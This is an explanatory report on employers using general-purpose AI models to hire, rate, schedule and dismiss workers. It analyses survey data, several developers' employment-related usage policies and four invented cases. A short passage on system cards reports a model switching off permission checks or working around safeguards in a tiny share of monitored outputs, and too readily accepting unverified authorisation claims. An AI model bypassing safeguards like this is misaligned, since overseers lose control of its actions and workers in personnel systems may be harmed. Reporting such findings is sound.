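# How developers' safety assumptions fail when general-purpose AI models are used to manage workers

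## How a general-purpose model comes to manage people

A general-purpose AI model is one that a company trains for many tasks rather than a single use. The best known are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Most people use them to write, program or look things up, but employers and managers also use them to sort job applications, draw up rotas, summarise a week's work, draft appraisals, and help decide who gets a raise and who loses a job. Software did some of this work long before chatbots existed, and researchers call the practice algorithmic management. Until recently, employers had to buy or build software for the purpose, but now a manager with a chatbot account can get a rating of an employee by asking for one.

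Several parties are involved when a model is used to manage workers. The developer trains the model and sets the rules for its use. The deployer, here usually an employer, puts it to use, often through a vendor's product that runs on the model. A manager at the employer types the request or reads the result. The affected worker is the employee or applicant whom the result concerns, and usually never uses the model, has no account with the developer and has not agreed to any of its terms.

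Managing workers involves more than hiring and firing. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, a brief on a survey of managers in six countries, sorts fifteen managerial tasks into three groups. Some tasks instruct workers, such as allocating shifts or assigning clients. Others monitor them, such as tracking the speed of their work or the tone of their calls. The rest evaluate them by setting targets, keeping leaderboards, rewarding good performance and punishing bad. The list omits hiring and dismissal, which have to be added. Employment decisions are decisions about a person's hiring, pay, hours, rating, promotion, discipline or dismissal, and more routine tasks inform them. For example, a summary of call logs, which looks like clerical work, can be used as evidence in a disciplinary meeting.

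### Three routes from the model to the worker

Suppose a manager has to write the yearly performance review of an employee who answers customers' queries. The review is a page of text and a rating from one to five, and the rating affects pay. A general-purpose model can become part of this process through a chatbot, HR software or an agent.

A manager using a chatbot pastes in some notes, the number of queries the employee closed and perhaps a customer's complaint, then asks for a draft and a suggested rating. The model has no other information about the employee, such as the three months they spent training new colleagues, unless the manager mentions it. The manager then copies the draft into the company's form, with or without changes. If this happens on a consumer account, the conversation passes through the developer's servers, and the developer can run automated checks on it for breaches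 of its rules. However, those checks have only a polite request for writing help to examine. The developer does not learn which rating the manager entered, how colleagues fared or whether the employee lost a bonus. Business accounts commonly put tighter limits on what the developer may keep and read. If the manager uses a personal account, the employer may know even less than the developer.

Lawyers who advise employers already describe it as ordinary for managers and HR staff to use general-purpose AI tools in disciplinary and grievance cases. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes managers pasting investigation notes or draft outcomes into AI tools, and HR teams using the tools to check their responses to grievances. In *Generative AI and dismissal*, Rhodes and Hornsey (2026) report that Microsoft's Copilot and ChatGPT are becoming commonplace among British managers and HR staff. They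 understand the appeal in misconduct cases, where someone may have to read a very long defence from the accused employee.

A manager using HR software may not think about a model at all, because the product just has a button that drafts the review. The vendor has written standing instructions for the model, and the employer has chosen the rating scale, the competencies that count and the records to include. The software sends all this to the model through a programming interface and displays the reply. The model's developer sees requests from the vendor's account and may work out that the product is for HR, but it won't necessarily know which employer a request comes from. If the vendor's own code ranks the team by score and flags the bottom tenth, the developer won't see that step, because it never reaches the model. If the vendor uses the model through a cloud company, or runs a downloadable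 model on its own machines, the developer may not see any text at all.

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and permissions that someone has given it. Here the employer could connect the agent to the personnel system, the query log, email and the calendar, and tell it to run the whole review round. The agent would collect the records, write the reviews, enter the ratings, book the meetings and open an improvement plan for anyone below a threshold. A developer that hosts the agent can see much of this activity, but only as a long series of small operations, such as opening a record or filling in a field. How much each operation matters depends on the employer's permissions, so the same rating could be a suggestion at one company and take effect overnight at another.

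There is little evidence on the agent route. TechIntelPro's *Lattice Report 2026* (2025) reports an announcement by Lattice, which sells HR software, that 42% of HR professionals use agentic AI. That figure would include professionals who use an agent to answer questions about holiday entitlement as well as those who use one to rate people.

On all three routes, the worker is managed by a configured system. The developer made only the model, and the deployer adds the prompts, data, tools, thresholds and permissions. Workers can see less of this system than anyone else involved. TechRadar's *Huge numbers of managers admit to using AI* reports that 26% of employees suspect AI generated their performance review, but employees usually can't confirm such a suspicion.

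### How common the practice is

The most quoted figures come from an online poll of 1,342 American managers with direct reports, which the careers site Resume Builder commissioned in June 2025. According to Resume Builder's *Half of Managers Use AI to Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired*, 65% used AI at work, and 94% of those, or about 60% of all the managers, used it for decisions about their direct reports. Within this last group, 78% used AI to determine raises, 77% promotions, 66% layoffs and 64% terminations. News reports tend to omit that these percentages apply only to that group. Among everyone polled, a little under half used AI to determine raises, and about 40% used it to determine layoffs.

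In the same poll, 5% of managers who use AI to manage people said they let it decide without human input all the time, 16% said often and 24% said sometimes. Roughly one in eight of all the managers polled answered "all the time" or "often". Nearly all said they would step in if they disagreed with a recommendation, but they can do so only if they review it. Only 32% had received formal training on the ethical use of AI in managing people, and 24% had received no training at all.

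The managers' answers about which tools they use are the most telling evidence of repurposing, meaning the use of a model for a task that its developer's tests or rules were not designed for. Asked which tool they relied on most, 53% of the AI-using managers named ChatGPT, 29% Copilot and 16% Google's Gemini. Only 3% named anything else. The law firm Proskauer noted this reliance on general-purpose chatbots over tools designed for managing employees, and suggested that employers may not realise how widespread the practice is. However, a majority of the managers also said that their company encouraged it, so not all of it is secret.

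The Resume Builder poll is decent evidence that managers use general-purpose chatbots in employment decisions, but poor evidence of how often the chatbots determine the outcome. Resume Builder sells to job seekers and gains from alarming headlines. The managers described their own behaviour, and the sample left out anyone with a household income under $75,000 or without at least an associate degree. The wording is a bigger problem, because "using AI to determine raises" could describe very different uses. Axios' *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* notes that the managers might be organising data for a review or asking ChatGPT whom to lay off next.

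Newer polls have some of the same faults. In July 2026 another careers site, ResumeTemplates.com, surveyed 1,000 American managers at companies with more than 500 employees. According to the summary in Kelly Education's *Technology & innovation*, 59% use AI to help decide who gets laid off, and 24% do so often or all the time. Performance was the most common factor that managers had AI weigh, at 80%, but 31% included sick days or medical leave and 14% included age. Of the managers, 58% could not confirm that their company had tested the tool for bias.

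*3 in 5 Managers Use AI to Decide Who Gets Laid Off*, the site's own account, reports that 43% of managers let AI decide a layoff alone at least occasionally, including 17% who do so often or all the time. If those percentages refer only to managers who use AI for layoffs, they equal about 25% and 10% of the whole sample. Of managers who were very confident in AI's layoff decisions, 80% let it run unsupervised at least occasionally, compared with 14% of those who were not very confident. Human supervision is therefore weakest among the managers least inclined to expect a mistake. These figures don't show that the practice has grown since 2025, because the two sites polled different kinds of managers and asked different questions.

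Polls about AI in hiring can produce very different results depending on their wording. *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, from the careers site MyPerfectResume, reports that 65% of hiring managers say AI automatically rejects applicants before a person sees them. The site surveyed 1,000 American hiring managers (O'Bannon, *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions*). CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports much lower figures from a March 2026 poll, in which 35% use AI to screen or rank applications and 13% say it can send messages or move candidates forward automatically on preset criteria. Rejecting and advancing applicants are different acts, but employers' practices can hardly differ as much as these figures do. A simple filter that drops applicants without a required licence might well count as "AI" in one poll and not in the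 other.

HR departments report less use than managers do. SHRM, the American association of HR professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of the respondents, 39% had AI in their HR function and 27% used it in recruiting, while 54% had no AI in HR and no plans to add it in 2026. (SHRM gives the sample as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another.) Sixty percent of organisations with at least 5,000 employees had AI in HR, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. HR Dive cites a further SHRM finding that 68% of organisations expected to use AI to monitor and evaluate performance. This is hard to reconcile with the 54% unless it describes a narrower group, such as organisations already using AI in HR.

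The gap between HR departments and managers is probably partly real, because HR professionals report on tools the organisation has adopted, which don't include a chatbot that a manager opens in a browser tab. It probably also comes partly from polls that attract keen users. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, which tracks American employees in general, found that 32% used AI at work a few times a week or more in August 2026, including 16% who used it daily.

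TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review* reported in October 2026 that 33% of 1,000 managers surveyed by the company Headway had used AI to write feedback or prepare a review. A similar survey a year earlier had found 41%. HR professionals also use AI to review managers' decisions. The Global Recruiter's *Workers Passed Over for Promotion Reconsidered After AI Use* (2026) describes research by the HR software vendor HiBob in which AI informed performance ratings (64%), promotions (51%) and redundancies (42%). Of the HR professionals who use AI to review such decisions, 57% said it had led them to reconsider someone the company had first passed over for promotion. HiBob has a commercial interest in this finding, but managers, who would otherwise make these judgments without AI, have biases too.

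European and international surveys have better samples, but they also count tools that don't use AI. In the OECD's representative survey of more than 6,000 managers, 90% of firms in the United States had adopted at least one algorithmic management tool, compared with 79% across four European countries and 40% in Japan. The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) reports that 24% of EU workers have their schedules set automatically and 21% their tasks. Eurofound's *A new world of work* reports that a computer program sets working hours "to a large or some extent" for 10% of workers and tasks for 16%.

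The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) collects estimates of algorithmic management that range from 14.5% of firms to 51.3% of workers, and attributes the range to differences in wording and in whom each survey counts. It adds that digital tools can end up being used for algorithmic management even when nobody designed them for it. None of the surveys cited here measures the use of general-purpose models separately in a representative sample. The safest reading is that at least a substantial minority of American managers consult these models on employment decisions, and that a smaller group, of uncertain size, sometimes accepts the answer without checking it.

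### What the developer has done by then

A developer does its main safety work on a model before any manager uses it. The developer first trains the model on a very large amount of text and other data, then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. It runs evaluations, which test what the model can do and how it behaves, such as whether it can write working code, would help someone build a weapon, or changes its answers with a person's race or sex. It publishes many of the results in a system card, a report released with the model that describes its tests and safeguards. It also publishes a usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with its models and binds them through the terms of service. Some policies include special conditions for employment. After release, the developer continues monitoring within the limits of what it can see.

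This work protects the employee in the performance review only if five assumptions are true. Developers do not usually list these assumptions, but their tests and rules depend on them.

1. Use: the developer has a fair idea of what people will do with the model, so that its tests and rules cover the tasks that matter.
2. Harmed party: the people whom the developer has in mind when it looks for harm include those whom the model is used on, and not only the user or the victims of a malicious user.
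3. Test validity: results from the developer's own tests still hold once an employer has added its prompts, records and thresholds.
4. Human review: a person able to change the output examines it before it takes effect.
5. Flow-down: each contract in the chain passes the developer's restrictions to the next party, so that a rule the vendor accepted also binds the employer.

These assumptions depend on one another. A developer cannot test every employer's configuration, so it has reason to rely on human review. It has no staff at the employer to do that review, so it has to require it by contract. When the contract is with a vendor, the requirement reaches the manager only if the vendor passes it on.

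## What usage policies allow an employer to do

Developers know that employers use their models to make decisions about workers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all name employment in their usage rules. None bans business customers from using a model to screen, rate or dismiss people, but all attach conditions, mainly that a person must review the result. An employer may use a model for an employment decision if it meets the developer's conditions or if they don't apply to that use. The main difficulty in interpreting the policies is working out when the conditions don't apply. All four developers also require customers to obey the law, so a use that complies with a policy can still be illegal.

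### Anthropic's list of employment tasks

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the most detailed employment clause of the four. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms. The policy sets special requirements for "High-risk AI Recommendations" in eleven areas, including credit, housing, medicine and employment. For job applicants, the employment entry covers screening, ranking, advancing, rejecting and hiring. For current workers, it covers promotion and demotion, changes to shifts, hours or pay, and any evaluation of performance or behaviour, including discipline, suspension and dismissal.

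An employer that uses Claude, Anthropic's model, to recommend any of these things has two duties. One is to have a qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation "meaningfully review" it before the employer acts on it. Anthropic defines a qualified person as someone with the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, plus a licence where the law requires one. Managers don't need a licence to manage, so an employer could probably count any experienced manager as qualified. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the reviewer must also know how models go wrong, and many managers have had no training in this.

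The employer must also tell the affected worker that AI helped produce the decision, but need not name the model.

Anthropic waives human review for a few decisions that wholly favour the person affected, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a public benefit. None of these are employment decisions, so a manager has to review a recommended raise as carefully as a recommended pay cut. This makes sense, because promoting one employee often means turning down another.

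The two duties don't apply to internal drafting, research, summarisation or analysis "that is not the ultimate High-risk AI Recommendation delivered". They also don't apply when the model carries out a decision that a person has already made, or applies a fixed rule, formula or algorithm without exercising judgment about the individual. And they don't apply to business operations that neither advise nor decide about a specific person, such as forecasting how many cashiers a shop will need on Saturday.

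Without exclusions like these, an employer might have to notify staff whenever someone in HR used Claude to tidy meeting notes. But the exclusions depend on the words "ultimate", "delivered" and "judgment", which Anthropic does not define.

Anthropic bans some uses outright, even with human review. Customers may not monitor people's movements, online activities or communications without their consent, and this includes analysing data that someone collected earlier. They also may not rate people on their trustworthiness or social behaviour "without notification or their consent", or build systems that infer emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

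The wording of the tracking ban doesn't limit it to governments, although these bans appear under a heading about surveillance, censorship and law enforcement, and many of the examples concern police or armies. The tracking ban exempts tracking that people have agreed to, but Anthropic doesn't say whether an employee agrees by signing a contract that mentions monitoring.

### What the 2025 version left out

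Anthropic's employment rules have not become steadily stricter. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect that June, classed résumé screening, hiring tools and other "employment determinations" as high-risk. It required a qualified professional to review decisions about individuals, which would include an employee's rating. But businesses had to disclose their use of AI only to their "customers or end users", and an employee rated by a manager is usually neither.

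The next version, which took effect on 15 September 2025, reduced the coverage. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) still listed employment as a high-risk use, but said the requirements applied only to "consumer-facing" outputs, not to business-to-business interactions. Anthropic presented this as a clarification prompted by the growing use of Claude inside companies.

As Anthropic explained the rule, its high-risk requirements covered only consumer-facing outputs. Some employment uses produce these, such as a recruitment chatbot that tells an applicant she was unsuccessful or a careers app that advises its users. But when a manager asks Claude to rate a subordinate, the output goes to the manager, not to a consumer. This isn't really a business-to-business use either, since the employee is not a business, but the requirements still didn't cover it. Under that explanation, an employer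 could have had Claude rank its staff and dismissed the lowest-ranked without anyone reviewing the ranking, and still have met the high-risk requirements. Anthropic's general bans, such as the one on discrimination, would still have applied.

The review clause itself, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *High-Risk Use Case Operator Safeguard Requirements*, required review of subjective decisions "directly affecting individuals or consumers", which plainly includes decisions about employees. An employer who read only that clause would have concluded that it had to review ratings, while one who read Anthropic's announcement would have concluded that it did not. The disclosure clause was clearer but weaker, since it applied only if the employer presented the model's output directly to the person. A manager who read Claude's assessment and then told the employee the result in a meeting did not have to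 disclose anything.

In the 2026 version, the requirements depend on what the output recommends, no longer on who sees it, and they apply to anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation. This closes the gap for decisions inside a company. The 2026 version also adds tasks that the 2024 version did not name, such as setting shifts and pay, and gives the person a decision is about a claim to be told, which neither the 2024 nor the 2025 version clearly did. For about fourteen months between the 2024 and 2026 versions, Anthropic required less of employers than it had before or does now.

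Anthropic's current policy is looser than its 2024 policy in one respect. In 2024 it banned all scoring of people on their trustworthiness or social behaviour, but it now bans such scoring only "without notification or their consent". If notification is enough, an employer could satisfy the rule by disclosing the scoring in the staff handbook.

### OpenAI's two sets of rules

OpenAI's rules probably affect more managers than any other developer's, since ChatGPT was the most popular tool in the Resume Builder poll. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November 2026, ban the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". Employment is one of twelve such areas. Where Anthropic lists employment tasks, OpenAI applies a general test of whether a step materially affects a person's rights, safety, access to essential services or "other consequential interests".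 Dismissal obviously does, and so does a pay cut. OpenAI doesn't specify who must review the action, what they must know or how closely they must look.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), in force from October of that year, banned the automation of high-stakes "decisions". The 2026 version refers instead to "actions", which include decisions, transactions, submissions and other steps. OpenAI calls this a clarification in its changelog, but the change matters for agents. Suppose an agent files a termination form and shuts off an employee's access to the building. Under the 2025 wording, the employer could have argued that the agent made no decision and only did the paperwork. Under the 2026 wording, filing the form is a submission and shutting off access is an action, so each needs human review if it materially affects the employee.

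Neither the 2025 version nor the current version of OpenAI's usage policies requires anyone to tell the affected worker about the model. The closest rule is in OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the contract for individual accounts, which forbids users to represent output as human-generated when it was not. A manager who tells an employee "I wrote every word of this" would break that rule if ChatGPT wrote the review. Simply signing the review might also break it, but the wording is unclear.

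Two of OpenAI's bans apply whether or not a person reviews the output, and both were already in the 2025 version. Under one of them, customers may not infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. This would rule out, for example, scoring call-centre staff on how cheerful they sound.

Customers also may not evaluate or classify people "based on their social behavior, personal traits, or biometric data". Taken literally, this would forbid much of a normal appraisal, since "works well with others" evaluates social behaviour and "shows initiative" describes a personal trait. OpenAI probably means something narrower, because its examples are social scoring, profiling and the inference of sensitive attributes, and it would be odd to permit employment decisions with human review but forbid most of what goes into them. Still, an employer cannot tell from the text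 which evaluations are acceptable.

OpenAI's terms for individual accounts are much stricter than the usage policies. They forbid users to rely on output about someone when the result could affect that person legally or materially, and they list employment decisions as an example. They make no exception for output that someone has reviewed, so a manager who carefully checks a personal ChatGPT account's assessment of an employee still may not use it to decide on a raise. The same manager could do so through the company's business account, which has different terms. Separate terms also apply to people who live in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

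This is the clearest prohibition in any of the developers' texts, and managers are unlikely to know about it. It appears in a list of warnings about accuracy, below the advice not to treat ChatGPT as a sole source of truth. The Resume Builder figures don't separate personal accounts from company ones, so they can't show how many managers would be breaking it.

### Google, Microsoft, Meta and open-weight models

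Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans automated decisions in high-risk domains, including employment, if they are made without human supervision and have "a material detrimental impact on individual rights". Each condition narrows the ban. Many workers have no right to a promotion or a particular shift, so an employer could argue that losing one does not affect their rights. Supervision could also mean only that someone watches a dashboard and can halt the process, even if they never look at an individual decision.

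Google's earlier wording was broader, though it too covered only automated decisions. Until December 2024, Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* banned "making automated decisions" in domains that affect people's rights or well-being, such as employment. The rewrite added the mention of supervision and the requirement of a detrimental impact on rights. Yet Google told users in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that the rewrite introduced no new policies and did not change enforcement. Google may always have understood "automated" to mean that no person was involved, in which case the mention of supervision only made that explicit. That doesn't explain the requirement of a detrimental impact on rights, which is narrower than an effect on well-being.

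Microsoft's Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct, last updated in April 2025, covers OpenAI's models when businesses use them through Microsoft's Azure cloud. When an application could have important consequences for someone's employment opportunities or financial position, among other things, the code requires "appropriate human oversight" of the application's decisions and actions. An earlier document, the *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, mentioned only decisions. Microsoft added actions well over a year before OpenAI did, in a revision that also introduced requirements for autonomous systems. Those systems must have controls that let people monitor them and intervene, especially when their actions are sensitive or irreversible.

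The word "application" fits HR software better than it fits a manager's conversation with a chatbot. If the manager pastes in notes and asks who should be dismissed, it isn't obvious what the application is.

Microsoft also requires applications to disclose when a decision is AI-generated, so that users don't mistake it for a person's decision or present it as one. This could help a worker whom an automated system has rejected, but it helps less when a manager has read and agreed with a recommendation, because the employer can then say that a person made the decision. Anthropic's duty still applies then, because it covers any decision based on a high-risk recommendation.

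Microsoft's ban on inferring emotions is wider than OpenAI's, with no exception for medical or safety reasons. Its code also bans "social scoring or predictive profiling" that would lead to unfair, detrimental or unfavourable treatment.

Meta's position is harder to establish. Somantix Ledger's *The Rest*, an issue of a newsletter on changes to companies' terms, reports that Meta copied six prohibitions from the EU AI Act into its global acceptable use policy for AI, including one on social scoring. In another issue, Somantix Ledger reports that six prohibitions had disappeared from Meta's terms and that it did not know whether the regional versions had kept them. Even if the ban on social scoring is in force, it does not require a person to review employment decisions.

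Employers can also use open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. The licence then takes the place of a usage policy. Some developers write their own licences, and Databricks, a company that hosts models for businesses, lists one for the Chinese model GLM-5.3. Others use standard open-source licences such as MIT or Apache 2.0, which do not restrict what people use the software for. An employer could let a model released under one of these standard licences dismiss workers without supervision and still comply with the licence.

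| Rules | Employment tasks covered | Human review | Telling the worker | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Screening, hiring, promotion, shifts, hours, pay, evaluation, discipline, dismissal | A qualified person who can change the recommendation, before the employer acts on it | Required | Internal analysis short of the final recommendation; fixed rules; decisions a person has already made; operations not about an individual |
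| OpenAI, usage policies, November 2026 | Any high-stakes action; no list of tasks | Required, with no detail on who or how | Not required | None specific to employment |
| OpenAI, individual accounts, January 2026 | Any use of output about a person that could materially affect them | Does not make the use acceptable | No duty, but users may not present output as human-generated | Business accounts; residents of the EEA, Switzerland and the UK |
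| Google, December 2024 | Automated decisions with a material detrimental impact on rights | "Human supervision" | No general duty, but users may not deceive people by claiming that only a human created the content | Possible exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or substantial public benefit |
| Microsoft, April 2025 | Decisions and actions in applications that may affect employment opportunities or finances | "Appropriate human oversight" | Applications must disclose AI-generated decisions | None specific to employment |
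| Meta, as Somantix Ledger describes it | Social scoring, though the ban may have lapsed | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| MIT and Apache 2.0 licences | None | None | None | Not applicable |

### Four invented cases

#### A summary of a year's messages

A sales manager gives a model every work message an employee sent in the past year and asks for a two-page summary. The manager reads only the summary, then rates the employee two out of five.

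Evaluating a worker's performance is on Anthropic's list. But the model wrote only a summary and the manager chose the rating, so the exclusion for internal summarisation seems to apply. If it does, nobody has to check the summary against the messages or tell the employee that it exists. The summary may still have determined the rating, because the manager knew about only the few messages it covered, out of several thousand. If the manager had also asked for a suggested rating, both of Anthropic's duties would have applied. The wording doesn't settle whether they apply when a summary describes the employee as "slow to reply and often short with colleagues", which evaluates behaviour but doesn't recommend anything.

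Anthropic's ban on tracking, however, covers communications and the analysis of data collected earlier. If it extends to ordinary work messages and the employee hasn't agreed to the analysis, the manager is not allowed to use Claude for this. So the same request could be free of special conditions or forbidden, depending on what Anthropic means by tracking and by agreement.

On a business account, the manager probably satisfies OpenAI's review requirement by reading the summary and choosing the rating. The ban on inferring emotions in the workplace is harder to comply with, because a model summarising a year of messages could easily remark, without being asked, that the employee seemed resentful after a reorganisation. OpenAI makes no exception for inferences that nobody requested. On a personal account in the United States, basing the rating on the summary breaches OpenAI's terms whatever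 the summary contains.

Google's and Microsoft's policies would largely allow the way the manager reached the rating, since a person made the decision. But both restrict monitoring people without their consent. Google bans all such tracking and monitoring, which could well include reading a year of someone's messages. Microsoft bans "ongoing surveillance" and "persistent tracking", terms that fit a single yearly summary less well.

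#### An automatic rota

A restaurant chain has an agent build next week's rota every Sunday night. The agent uses sales forecasts, staff availability and notes from shift supervisors, and sends the rota to everyone's phone without a manager looking at it.

Anthropic lists setting or changing shifts and hours, so a qualified person has to review the rota before it goes out, and the staff have to know that AI helped to produce it. The agent reads the supervisors' notes and may give the busy Friday shift to whoever seems most reliable, which is a judgment about individuals. The chain would therefore have a poor argument if it said that the agent only applies a formula, although the argument would be good if the agent rotated the weekend shifts in alphabetical order. Many real systems would fall between these two. An agent that balances forty people's requests against a forecast, for example,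 makes many small choices that no rule dictates, but it may not be judging any of the forty.

How OpenAI's policies apply depends on the stakes. Sending out the rota is certainly an action, but moving someone's start time by half an hour probably doesn't affect their consequential interests, while cutting their week from thirty hours to twelve does. The agent may make both changes in the same rota, and the chain won't distinguish between them until someone checks. OpenAI also doesn't explain how to treat small changes that add up, such as the loss of one hour a week over several months.

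A lost shift costs an hourly worker money, so Microsoft's reference to a person's financial position probably covers the rota. Google's policy is the most favourable to the chain. Unless their contracts or the law entitle staff to particular hours, the chain can argue that the rota has no detrimental impact on their rights.

#### A ranking for layoffs

A software company has to cut eight of the forty people in a department. The director gives a model their reviews, salaries and project records and asks it to rank them by how much they are likely to contribute next year. The director and the head of HR discuss the list for an hour, swap two names and dismiss eight people.

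Anthropic's employment entry uses the word "ranking" for candidates, but it also covers evaluation and termination, so the company's ranking is almost certainly a high-risk recommendation. The hour's discussion is some evidence of review, but determining whether such reviews protect anyone requires evidence beyond the policy text. The company must also tell the eight that it used AI. It is less clear whether it must tell the other thirty-two, though it made a decision about them as well, and some may have kept their jobs only because of the ranking.

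The company could try to avoid both duties by arguing that the ranking was internal analysis, that it was only one input among several, and that the employees received letters, not a ranking. This argument works if a recommendation is "delivered" only when it reaches the worker, and it would then work for nearly every layoff. However, the review duty also applies before a recommendation "is used to implement a decision", and the director used the ranking to implement one. This makes the narrow reading of "delivered" hard to defend, but Anthropic's text doesn't exclude it.

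OpenAI permits the model's ranking of workers on a business account because people reviewed it, and the employer doesn't have to tell anyone about it. The ban on classifying people by personal traits could still apply if the model ranked someone low for lacking adaptability, but probably not if it ranked people only on completed projects. The director isn't allowed to use the ranking on a personal account in the United States.

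The director and the head of HR supplied oversight, which meets Google's condition of human supervision. Microsoft's code is harder to apply, because a forecast of each person's contribution is arguably predictive profiling, and dismissal is unfavourable treatment. Read literally, the code forbids the whole exercise, even with oversight. Microsoft is very unlikely to intend this, because the same reading would also forbid a company to promote one employee over another based on a forecast.

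#### Dismissal after three late arrivals

A warehouse has a rule that anyone who clocks in late three times in a quarter loses their job. An AI agent reads the time records, counts the late arrivals, sends the dismissal letter and closes the employee's account, all without a person looking at the case.

Termination is the harshest of the four outcomes and the one to which the duties in Anthropic's usage policy are least likely to apply. It is on the policy's list, but the exclusion applies because the agent follows a fixed rule and exercises no judgment about the individual. The policy therefore doesn't require the warehouse to have a person review the dismissal or to tell the employee that AI was involved.

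One reason for the exclusion is that the model adds little risk of its own, since a spreadsheet could apply the same rule. Another is that Anthropic is regulating the use of its model rather than the fairness of warehouse rules. But the agent could misread a record, for example by counting a shift that a supervisor had moved, and nobody would have to check for the mistake.

The warehouse could make its rule kinder by excusing lateness for a good reason and letting the agent decide whether a cancelled train or a sick child qualifies. The agent would then be exercising judgment about an individual, so Anthropic would require both review and disclosure. An employer that wants to avoid these duties therefore has a reason to prefer the stricter rule, which ignores employees' explanations.

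OpenAI's policy has no exclusion for fixed rules. Dismissal materially affects the employee, and the agent carries it out without human review, so the warehouse breaches the policy. Under the October 2025 wording, the warehouse might have argued that its managers made the decision when they wrote the rule and that the agent only executed it. The policy now includes the word "actions", which removes most of that defence. The warehouse could still argue that the managers' approval of the rule was the human review, because OpenAI doesn't specify whether a person has to look at each case.

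The same claim would be weaker under Microsoft's code, which requires people to be able to monitor an autonomous system and intervene in sensitive or irreversible actions. They can't intervene in a dismissal if they learn of it only after the letter has gone out. Google requires only supervision, so a weekly report to a manager who can reinstate people might be enough.

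## What developers test, and whose harm they test for

An employer needs to know how well a model would do a task, as well as whether the usage policy allows it. Developers' main public evidence on performance is in their system cards. These include many tests of whether a model would help someone build a weapon or break into a computer, or would deceive its user, but very little on whether it would treat an employee fairly. The closest test in recent cards is a multiple-choice one about stereotypes, which Anthropic still reports and OpenAI seems to have dropped.

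### What the system cards cover

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, is more than 200 pages long. The two are the same model, but Fable is available to any customer and has stronger safeguards against biological and cyber misuse. Much of the card deals with weapons, hacking and the chance that the model will act against its developer's wishes. Anthropic also tests how the model handles requests that endanger children, users who talk about suicide or eating disorders, and attempts to hijack an agent with hidden instructions. The section on bias covers political even-handedness, elections and a demographic benchmark called BBQ. No heading in the card mentions hiring, performance ratings or dismissal.

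Anthropic announced a newer version in November in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mowshowitz's section-by-section commentary on that model's card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), also has no heading on demographic bias or employment. But Mowshowitz concentrates on what is new, so Anthropic may simply have repeated its earlier bias tests.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has no heading on demographic bias or sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter its user or agree with them too readily) in its sections on safety, robustness, health, hallucinations and alignment. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, had sections on both and included BBQ results for bias. OpenAI may still run both tests without publishing the results.

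One heading in the Astra card, on avoiding misaligned behaviour in realistic work environments, sounds closer to managing workers, but misaligned behaviour usually means that a model acts against its instructions or its developer's intentions. An agent that ranks forty people by a bad criterion, as instructed, isn't misaligned in this sense.

Google's cards are much shorter. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind hopes that more information about training data and intended uses will help others build responsible products on the model. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) is likewise meant to provide essential information about limitations, mitigations and safety performance. The Gemini 3 Pro card gives safety scores for broad categories, such as the safety of text replies, their tone and unjustified refusals, none of which concerns decisions about employees.

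The tests below come closest to employment decisions.

| Test | Design | Result | Possible bearing on workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (Anthropic, Mythos 5.1) | Multiple-choice questions about two people from different social groups | 100% correct when the text leaves the answer open, 89.9% when it gives the answer | Reliance on stereotypes |
| Political even-handedness (Anthropic, Mythos 5.1) | 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing viewpoints; Claude grades the replies | 98.3% | None directly, but similar pairs could compare two employees |
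| Behavioural audit (Anthropic, Mythos 5.1) | Automated search for misaligned conduct | Accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 | A manager who falsely claims that HR has approved a dismissal |
| Monitoring of internal use (Anthropic, Mythos 5.1) | Checks on the model's work inside Anthropic | Worked around safeguards or switched off permission checks in under 0.01% of monitored outputs | An agent that exceeds its permissions in a personnel system |
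| Harmful requests to agents (OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra) | Requests such as help with fraud or a violent attack | Safer than GPT-5.6 Sol | Managers with criminal aims |

Anthropic found that, in the cases from its internal monitoring, the model was trying to complete the user's task and had no goal of its own. This is more reassuring for a manager than for a worker, since the task may be to dismiss the worker.

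Privacy tests have a similar limit. In its card for another model, Sonnet 5, Anthropic mentions updating its tests on tracking and surveillance to keep up with new threats and "adversarial behaviors". These tests could apply to workplace monitoring, but the description suggests that Anthropic has hostile users in mind, and a company that openly reads its staff's messages to prepare their appraisals may not look hostile.

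### How the BBQ benchmark works

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which Parrish and colleagues published in 2021, tests whether models rely on stereotypes. Each item starts with a short text about two people from different groups. In an example that Anthropic gives, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old organise a book club, and the question is which of them was forgetful. The model can choose either person or "unknown". The correct answer is "unknown", because the text doesn't indicate who was forgetful.

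A second version adds that the 22-year-old could not remember some members' names, which makes the 22-year-old the correct answer. If a model still picks the 78-year-old, the stereotype has overridden the text. Other items reverse the roles, so the correct answer sometimes fits the stereotype and sometimes contradicts it.

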